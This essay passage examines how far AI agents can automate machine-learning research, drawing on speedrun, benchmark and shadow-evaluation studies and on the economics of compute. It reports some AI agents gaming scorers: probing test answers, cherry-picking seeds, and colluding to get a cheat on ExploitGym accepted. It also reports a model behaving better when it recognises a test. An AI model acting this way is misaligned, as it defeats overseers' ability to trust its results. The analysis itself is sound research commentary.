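Published papers are also incomplete, because they mostly report methods that worked and leave out details for the same reasons the articles about lasers did. Missing details are less of a problem in machine learning because so much of the work is software. A copied program includes every line, even those its author never thought to mention, while a circuit diagram leaves out the length of the wires. Records of failures are harder to get. Companies that train large models have private logs of their experiments, and a model trained on those logs could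 learn, as a new employee does, from mistakes that outsiders never hear about.

Most research taste belongs to the second of the four degrees of understanding, knowing when a method works and how much it helps, although the researcher has never written it down. This makes it harder to defend the strong form of premise 2 of the argument from success without theory, that people improved AI without understanding it, because they rarely chose what to try blindly. It weakens premise 4, that automated researchers can carry out the same process, less, because machines have already learned some of the same judgement from examples.

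Judgement learned from examples can go out of date. When Wen and colleagues gave the same training to GPT-3.5, an older model whose knowledge ended in 2021, its accuracy rose only from 45% to 53.7%. They suspected that its outdated knowledge of AI research and weaker reasoning limited the gain. In management research, by contrast, a model trained on decade-old decisions still beat the leading general models and panels of experts. Machine learning changes faster than management research, so an automated researcher would have to keep learning from new experiments, as people do.

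## What automated researchers can do so far

Predicting which of two ideas will win is only a small part of research. Premise 4 of the argument from success without theory is that automated researchers can carry out the whole process of proposing a change, running the experiment, interpreting the result and deciding what to try next. By late 2026, AI agents had done this well on verifiable tasks, where a program can score the result without human judgment, but much worse on open-ended research, where somebody has to decide what to measure and what would count as an answer.

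### Overnight experiments on one GPU

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets an AI agent improve the training of a language model. His announcement, which Garry's List quotes, describes about 630 lines of code that run on a single GPU. A person writes the agent's instructions in a text file, and the agent edits the training code, including the architecture, the optimizer and any hyperparameter. Each training run lasts five minutes, and the agent keeps a change if the validation loss is lower at the end.

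At five minutes each, twelve runs fit into an hour and about 100 into a night. The fixed time makes the runs comparable even when the agent changes the size of the model. But it also favours changes that suit that GPU and improve results within five minutes. A larger model that would do better after a day of training may still be behind at that point.

Bansal (2026) reports in *Karpathy's Autoresearch* that agents made 110 changes in 12 hours to the code of nanochat, Karpathy's larger project, and lowered the loss without slowing training. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy as concluding that a swarm of agents could work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient proxy, such as training a smaller network. Such proxies are useful, but the *DataDecide* experiments found that they are not always right.

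### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

The contest that produced Muon is a harder test, because agents have to compete with skilled people. In one version, entrants try to train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible, changing only the optimizer, the starting weights and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company had two agents work on this for two weeks, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. They ran about 10,000 experiments, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. The Claude agent reached that loss in 2,930 steps, while the human record was 2,990.

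The agents had a lot of help. Staff intervened about 100 times, though mostly to check what an agent was doing. The agents could also read other competitors' proposals, and the winning recipe combined several of them. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

The agents also sometimes made the familiar mistake of testing a new optimizer without first retuning its step size, and so rejected methods that might have worked. Soap was one of these, though the Claude agent's record recipe later used a form of it.

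In August the company repeated the experiment without internet access, starting from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps. By then a competitor had claimed 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, each on eight GPUs for up to eight days. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe with eight fixed seeds and beat the target loss by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries.

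| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

GPT-5.5 had reached about 2,950 steps in May, when it could read other people's work. Its August run lasted only about a day, which may explain part of the difference, but the published ideas probably mattered a lot. Small gaps in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Fable 5's lead of nearly 200 steps is much harder to explain by chance.

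Most of the models found similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The best ones ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests with more seeds, went back to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. When single changes stopped working, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that simple hill climbing misses, because each change made the result worse alone but the two together improved it.

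It is unclear how much of this would help train a large model. Prime Intellect says it is not strongly convinced that methods from the speedrun would scale, though developers of much larger models have adopted Muon.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), gave agents a research problem from AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this with today's models, researchers train a strong model on answers from a weak one, and see how much of the strong model's ability they can bring out. They measure it as:

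performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher scores 60%, and the strong student would score 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the student scores 75% when trained on the weak teacher's answers instead, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 of it within five days. The agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, shared their findings on a forum, and cost about $18,000.

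The comparison makes the agents look better than they are, because the two people were tuning old methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect turned the test data into validation data. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Some worked out the correct answer to a test question by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks.

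People also gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without these directions, the nine agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Clark discussed this in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), and wrote that the real question is when machines will be able to propose research directions themselves.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another method worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried a top method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that they had not gotten a clear enough signal from the larger model, and that a better way of questioning it might work. They also concluded that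 the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents used to find them.

A follow-up in August had more success with a larger model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception. The best method against deception worked better than ideas from experienced researchers, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Anthropic cautions that the tests only approximate behaviour in real use, and that nobody checked whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

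### Inventing methods or tuning them

The speedrun and the weak-to-strong problem each test one narrow skill. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent has to improve one component of a system, such as the optimizer or the loss function. The agent sees the code of at least three human methods, and its own method has to work in at least three settings. The benchmark rejects models above a size limit, because otherwise agents could raise their scores just by making the model bigger.

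On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best human methods average only 42.6 overall, because different methods score best on different measures. Agents could test their code three times before the final submission.

| Model | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
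| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

The agents' results differed greatly between areas. On the 13 tasks in optimization and theory, three of the five agents beat the best human methods, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.1, compared with 41.3 for the human methods. In computer vision and image generation, no agent scored above 34.4, below the human methods' 41.3. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

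The team also told the agents to improve an existing method by ordinary engineering, to see whether they are better at tuning than inventing. The three weaker models did better with this instruction, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well either way. Experts who read the submissions found that most recombined parts of the human methods. New components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why they should help, though Shazeer's gated layers had shown that an unexplained idea can still be good.

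The agents did badly when they had to plan their own proxy experiments. In five tasks on training language models, they normally tested their ideas on a model with 345 million parameters. The team let them use the computing power of two of these tests for up to 20 smaller ones, and choose the model sizes and amounts of text themselves. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the computing power it was allowed.

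Another experiment comes close to directly testing premise 3, that improving AI does not require understanding it. Some agents received the derivations and reasoning behind the human methods, or background theory from textbooks. The gains were generally modest, and agents improved as much by trying more versions. So these agents were not held back by a lack of available theory. The experiment can't show that theory is useless, because the models had probably learned much of it in training.

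### Two unpublished papers

Every task described so far came with a score. In an August 2026 study, Kirgis and colleagues tested research without one. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as conference reviewers. In this setup, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewer has already spent months on the problem.

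One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, separate GPU credit, and web access. The team helped only by fixing a software bug, extending the original five-day deadline by a day, and asking for a more readable draft.

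The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. They solved every technical problem except for that one bug, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

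The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on TabPFN 1 out of 6. The second agent tried a few ways of using TabPFN's internal signals, and when those failed, it concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures.

| Failure | What happened |
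|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what makes a good paper | Both agents relied mostly on small, hand-picked or artificial data. |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | They answered basic objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. |
| Failure to start again | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then kept to its negative result for the remaining days. |
| Poor use of resources | Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent. |
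| Drift from instructions | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and neither agent followed the rules on how long to explore. |

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws to the agents, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. But the reviews mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. Most of the surveyed collaborators had expected the agents to cheat by selecting favourable results, but they did not. They reported failures openly and gave up their more impressive claims when the evidence went against them.

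The team then repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real dataset instead of relying on artificial changes, but it made nearly all the same mistakes. It also mismanaged its budget in a different way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

Kirgis and colleagues admit that two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The software bug repeatedly made the agents lose part of their working memory. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. The team could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Some of the team's members are known for doubting that AI will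 soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, which could have influenced how they designed the study.

The study also had no human comparison. The original papers had taken months, and nobody gave another researcher the same question and six days to work on it. A person might also have failed to write an acceptable paper in that time. But the two Claude agents settled on their approaches early, so time was not their main obstacle.

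### Everyday work at OpenAI and Epoch AI

Records of daily work cover many more tasks than the shadow evaluations, though they are harder to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

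High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that the agents produced, so the company's research still depended on people to set priorities and judge the results. We can't conclude from this that the agents plan badly, because a plan can be much shorter than the code that carries it out, and researchers may prefer to make the decisions themselves.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Udinmwen (2026) highlights the same contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

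Verifiable tasks are easier to automate than open-ended ones, but the low figure for serving code shows that they can still be hard. A program can check whether such code runs, how fast it is and whether its output is correct, but the agents failed three times out of four. The rise from 23% to 46% is difficult to interpret because researchers choose what to hand over. They may have learned which tasks suit the agents, or started giving them harder ones.

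The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, but no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which could keep them from recognizing a poor first attempt and trying again.

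A few days later the evaluation group METR published its own assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Missing understanding, persistence or training?

The agents may fail because they don't understand the systems they work on. If so, extra time should help them little and good explanations should help them a lot. The TabPFN agent drew a general conclusion from a few failed signals, which fits this explanation. The MLS-Bench results fit it less well, because extra theory made little difference.

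Some speedrun agents were also able to find out why something failed. When Kimi K3's version of Soap produced a very high loss of 4.79, the agent ran it on a tiny problem with a known solution. It found that Soap's steps were almost at right angles to the gradient, traced this to an average that Soap stores, and fixed the fault. The loss fell to 3.57, but Muon's was about 3.31, so the agent dropped Soap. The test on a tiny problem is close to the simple experiments that Rahimi had asked for.

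Kimi K3 also found settings that made Muon's orthogonalization almost exact, but training with them raised the loss slightly, from 3.287 to 3.289. Keller Jordan had already found that Muon tolerates large errors in that step.

Agents sometimes give up too soon, but making them continue solves only part of the problem. In its first speedrun session, the Claude agent stood idle for about 22 hours because it repeatedly concluded that it had run out of options. After a restart, it found a competitor's new method that became part of its record recipe. Persistence was not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose software restarted it whenever it stopped early. The GPT-5.5 agent in the speedrun almost never stopped, and sometimes spent hours adjusting the same settings. On MLS-Bench, more attempts helped with the easier tasks but soon stopped helping with a hard one.

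A third possibility is that the models have had little practice at long research projects. If so, they should improve as developers train them on such work, and improve soonest at tasks with a score, because training can use the score as a reward. In the talk *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026), a researcher at Prime Intellect suggested training models on the speedrun itself and rewarding them for beating the last record. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out that future agents could also train on the failed ideas recorded in agents' logs.

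To reward agents for open-ended research, developers would need a way to recognise a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might provide one, since they correctly rejected the agents' drafts. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good paper.

The large gap between older and newer models in the speedrun fits the training explanation, but general improvements in reasoning could have produced it too. A better test would repeat the shadow evaluations with models trained heavily on verifiable research. If those models also wrote much better papers, practice on scored tasks would be enough to teach some of the missing judgment. If only their benchmark scores rose, premise 4 would hold for the parts of research that can be scored, and people would still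 have to do the rest.

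## The cost of trial and error as models grow

Even with better judgment, automated researchers would still need compute to run their experiments. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours to set a speedrun record with a model of 124 million parameters, and the largest models have thousands of times as many parameters. This suggests a more modest version of the complexity brake that is harder to rebut. Researchers may not need to understand AI to improve it, but without understanding they need more trials for each improvement, and each trial takes more compute as models grow. Trial and error could still work in principle but take too much compute to be practical.

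### The price of a success

Suppose each trial costs c and succeeds with probability p. It takes 1/p trials on average to get one success, so:

expected cost per success = c/p

| | Cost of a trial | Chance of success | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 1 | 1 in 20 | 20 |
| Large models | 10 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Large models, with better screening of ideas | 10 | 1 in 25 | 250 |

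In this example, trials on large models cost ten times as much and succeed a fifth as often, so each success costs 50 times as much. If researchers understand the system well enough to reject most bad ideas without testing them, the cost per success falls from 1,000 units to 250, a saving of 750. A theory that provided this understanding and cost 5,000 units to develop would recover its cost after seven successes.

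Researchers without a theory can also screen ideas by running small proxy experiments. Suppose they have 10,000 ideas, of which 100 would work in a large model. A small test costs 0.1 units and passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. Testing everything costs 1,000 units, and full trials of the 2,060 ideas that pass cost another 20,600. This yields 80 successes at 270 units each, not much more than with the theory. But if the small test passes good ideas at the same 20% rate as bad ones, each success costs 1,050 units, slightly more than with no screening. The cost of trial and error therefore depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones.

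The formula gives every success the same value. But a 1% saving is worth a hundred times as much on a training run that costs a hundred times as much, so developers of large models can afford to spend more on each improvement.

### Gains that grow with scale

A 2024 study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced this gain.

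A research team began with ablations on a small transformer, changing parts such as the normalization, the optimizer and the activation function. Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes made together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. The team then included other researchers' estimates for better data, mixture-of-experts designs and better ways of cutting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than the efficiency gain they were trying to explain.

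Scale seems to explain most of the difference. When Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the trend implies a factor of 352. Correcting Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law led developers to train smaller models on more text, which contributes another factor of 3.7. The team estimates the total gain at 3,360, or 11.7 doublings, of which the switch to transformers and the corrected scaling law account for about 10.4.

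Small experiments can lead researchers to reject methods that would work better at scale. Suppose a new method is only 0.8 times as efficient as the old one in a small experiment, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. In a run 10,000 times as large, it would be 12.8 times as efficient. A team that tested it only at the small size would probably reject it, even though it could cut the computing power needed for the large run by more than 90%. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such methods may exist. If they do, a shortage of computing power would make improvements harder to discover as well as to use.

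The main example, the transformer, is less troubling because it already beat the LSTM at the smallest sizes. A small-scale test would have shown that it was the better architecture, though it would have underestimated the advantage. The smaller changes made to transformers since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size tested, which is encouraging for researchers who use small models as proxies for large ones. An automated researcher could probably find many more improvements of that kind in small models, but it would be more likely to overlook or undervalue the rare idea that matters most at large scale.

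The figure of 352 is also a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might have scaled better with more tuning. When they raised or lowered the difference between the two trends by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

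A lab that can't afford more experiments might still make progress by choosing them more carefully. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, and adding more of one soon becomes useless without more of the other.

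*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a standard formula to combine researchers and computing power for experiments into a single measure of research effort. The table applies this formula to a lab that gets 100 times as many researchers, human or automated, but no more computing power. The table assumes that the two inputs start with equal weight.

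| Elasticity of substitution | Effect on research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | Just under twice as much |
| 0 | No change |

To estimate σ, they gathered data on staff, wages, chip prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make researchers and computing power strong substitutes, and their second was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the second estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing.

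The estimates conflict because they measure computing power differently. The first counts calculations, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Labs bought far more of them per researcher, as one would expect if computing can replace labour. The second counts experiments close to the size of a lab's largest model. Those models grew so quickly that a near-full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, yet labs still devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, as people tend to do when they can't manage without something. Which estimate to believe depends partly on whether useful experiments have to be nearly full-sized.

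Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct record of how much computing power went into research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-full-size experiments constant, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way.

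Their second model also includes a number for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If researchers can trust results from runs a thousandth of the full size, they can do 1,000 experiments with the compute of one full-size run. A theory such as μP, which lets a team copy settings from a small model to a large one, raises this number and so has much the same effect as buying more chips.

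An experiment would be more informative than the historical data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

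Other industries have kept progressing even as each advance took more effort. In a 2020 paper, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared rates of improvement with the number of people working to achieve them. They calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a fairly steady rate because the industry kept adding researchers.

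AI seems to follow the same pattern at a much faster pace. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so the computing power needed for a given result falls by two thirds. They estimate that the staff and experimental computing power of leading labs also roughly tripled each year. If both trends held, each tripling of efficiency took about three times as much research effort as the last.

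One reply is that efficiency did keep growing, perhaps faster than that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score. It measures how much the score rises with computing power among Llama models trained by the same method, and attributes the rest of the field's improvement to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that efficiency grew sixfold per year, but results differed so much across three generations of Llama models that the full range ran from no gain to fiftyfold. The paper also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

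The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. These models become 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but they stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, which means zero annual progress. The gain over the LSTM can keep growing without any new ideas, because bigger training budgets widen the transformer's lead.

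In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training. Public estimates of training computation had typically been too high, so analysts who relied on them probably underestimated the contribution of algorithms. But these figures exclude the experiments that led up to each training run, and Kaplan still describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

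Fast progress therefore suggests that complexity has not yet stopped trial and error from working. Each success may still have become more expensive, because labs have been spending much more on research each year. If money, chips or electricity eventually limit the growth in spending, AI itself will have to supply the extra research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, another score that combines many benchmarks, to estimate how much research effort a better model would need to add. By their figures, gaining one point through better algorithms requires about 15% more efficiency. Further improvements also become harder to find at about the same rate, so the lab then needs about 15% more research effort to maintain its pace. If a model that is one point better doesn't add at least that much, progress will slow once staff and computing power stop growing.

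Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with reports from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is too high. They also expect each point to be worth more as models improve, so they don't rule out the gain per point crossing the threshold soon.

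### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Automated researchers could lower the cost of a success in two ways. They could do the work of a trial more cheaply than people, and they could run many small experiments to choose better candidates for the big ones. The saving from cheaper labour is limited. If researchers' time makes up 60% of the cost of a trial, even free labour leaves the other 40%, so the cost of a success falls by at most a factor of 2.5. The saving from choosing better candidates has no such fixed limit, but it depends on how well small experiments predict the results of big ones.

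Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter, *Interconnects*, that other kinds of friction will prevent runaway progress. His *State of play of AI progress*, from April 2025, cites Allen's complexity brake and argues that research relies on examining data, building intuitions and sometimes launching a large run on little more than a feeling. Lambert gives the example of a small set of artificial training examples, meant to teach a model to follow instructions, that unexpectedly improved its mathematics. He calls this a lucky find, not something anyone could have reached through incremental improvement. But a program that tries thousands of datasets will make lucky finds too, provided it measures mathematics as well as the ability the data was meant to improve.

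In March 2026 he developed the argument in *Lossy self-improvement*. A runaway process would need AI systems that improve their successors, gains that grow with each generation, and no loss of efficiency along the way. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, for three reasons:

- **Automatable research is too narrow.** Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in gaining it without damaging other abilities.
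- **Extra agents add less and less.** Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and people have trouble supervising them. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day.
- **People control the resources.** Labs already compete internally for computing power, and Lambert doubts that they will hand billions of dollars' worth to agents working alone.

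The weak-to-strong experiment supports his second point, since nine agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models such duplication with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter. At a value of 0.5, 100 times as much parallel effort speeds up progress only tenfold. However, people could be only a temporary bottleneck if agents learn to assign tasks to one another.

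His third point looks weaker than it did in March. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share may have started tiny, and running a coding assistant takes much less computing than letting it train large models. But labs are clearly willing to move resources towards automated researchers they find useful.

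Newer evidence also counts against Lambert's expectation of steady progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal records, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

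Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the computing power used for experiments probably grew too, because a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI quadrupled effective labour, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast, enough to explain the doubling by itself. But if experimental computing power also doubled, that alone would multiply the speed of progress by almost 1.4. Allowing for such growth, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration at less than half.

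Even with the lower share, AI has measurably sped up research. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where Lambert also expected rapid gains. His doubts are mainly about new approaches to AI, which appear too rarely for a year of data to show whether they are arriving faster.

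## Trial and error when failures are dangerous

Trial and error is acceptable when a failed trial wastes only time and computing power. Failures do far more harm when people rely on the system, or when it can do damage by itself. Rahimi made this distinction in 2017. "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," he wrote in a passage that Live Science quotes, but he wanted something better for health care.

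A method can improve a system's test score without making the system reliable in conditions nobody has tested. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia in X-rays, and its staff use a portable machine for the sickest patients. The model may learn to treat images from that machine as a sign of pneumonia. This raises its score even on held-out X-rays from the same hospital, because the same pattern holds there. At a second hospital, where staff use the portable machine for everybody, the model would raise many false alarms. More tests at the first hospital would not reveal the problem, but somebody who knew how the model reached its answers could predict it.

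### When a high score misses the goal

Researchers who keep whatever scores best will also keep any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour they don't want. Suppose a lab trains 1,000 versions of a coding agent, and 10 of them have learned to trick the program that marks their work. Versions that don't cheat score 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and cheating adds 10 points. The best of the 990 that don't cheat will score about 76.5 and the best of the 10 that do about 83, so a lab that keeps the top scorer will almost always keep one that cheats.

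Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that OpenAI agents working on a benchmark called ExploitGym took no more than four hours to find a general way to cheat, then cooperated for days to get the scoring program to accept it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the agents kept to one limit by not trying to manipulate people, but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of their training. He writes that rewarding good behaviour works well on average but depends on training that covers the right situations.

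Cheating during training is worse than cheating on a final test, because training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Clark warns that if the best way to solve a training task is to cheat, the model learns that cheating is good.

Researchers could also score safety, but that is harder. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that a program can easily check whether code runs or a sum is right, but honesty and willingness to accept correction are difficult even to define. He therefore expects automated research to speed up capabilities much more than alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, including in situations people did not foresee.

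A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but measurements of its internal activity suggested that it recognised the test in 29%. When researchers suppressed the activity linked to this recognition, misbehaviour rose modestly. A safety score may therefore be somewhat too high, and repeating the same test would not correct it.

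### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

The best-known use of the word "alchemy" in AI safety is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" is about plans to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can make AI more capable without understanding it. Their argument depends on this, because if building a superintelligence required a theory of intelligence, companies would have to acquire the theory first. They therefore agree with much of the argument that machine learning can succeed without theory, but they regard its conclusion as a reason for alarm.

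The book's online supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, argues that safety is different. Engineers usually learn to make dangerous machines safe by studying accidents. Early submarines often flooded or exploded, but modern military ones rarely implode. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to study what went wrong. Until then, researchers can experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that weakness makes them a poor guide to systems that could. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The test fails because a sensible thief would repay the ten dollars to get the billion.

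The argument doesn't require alignment to be unusually difficult. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* uses LeCun's favourite example to consider what would have happened if a serious mistake had killed everyone. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, but other engineers could examine the wreckage and build a better boiler. Without the chance to learn from failures, even a problem of ordinary difficulty could be fatal.

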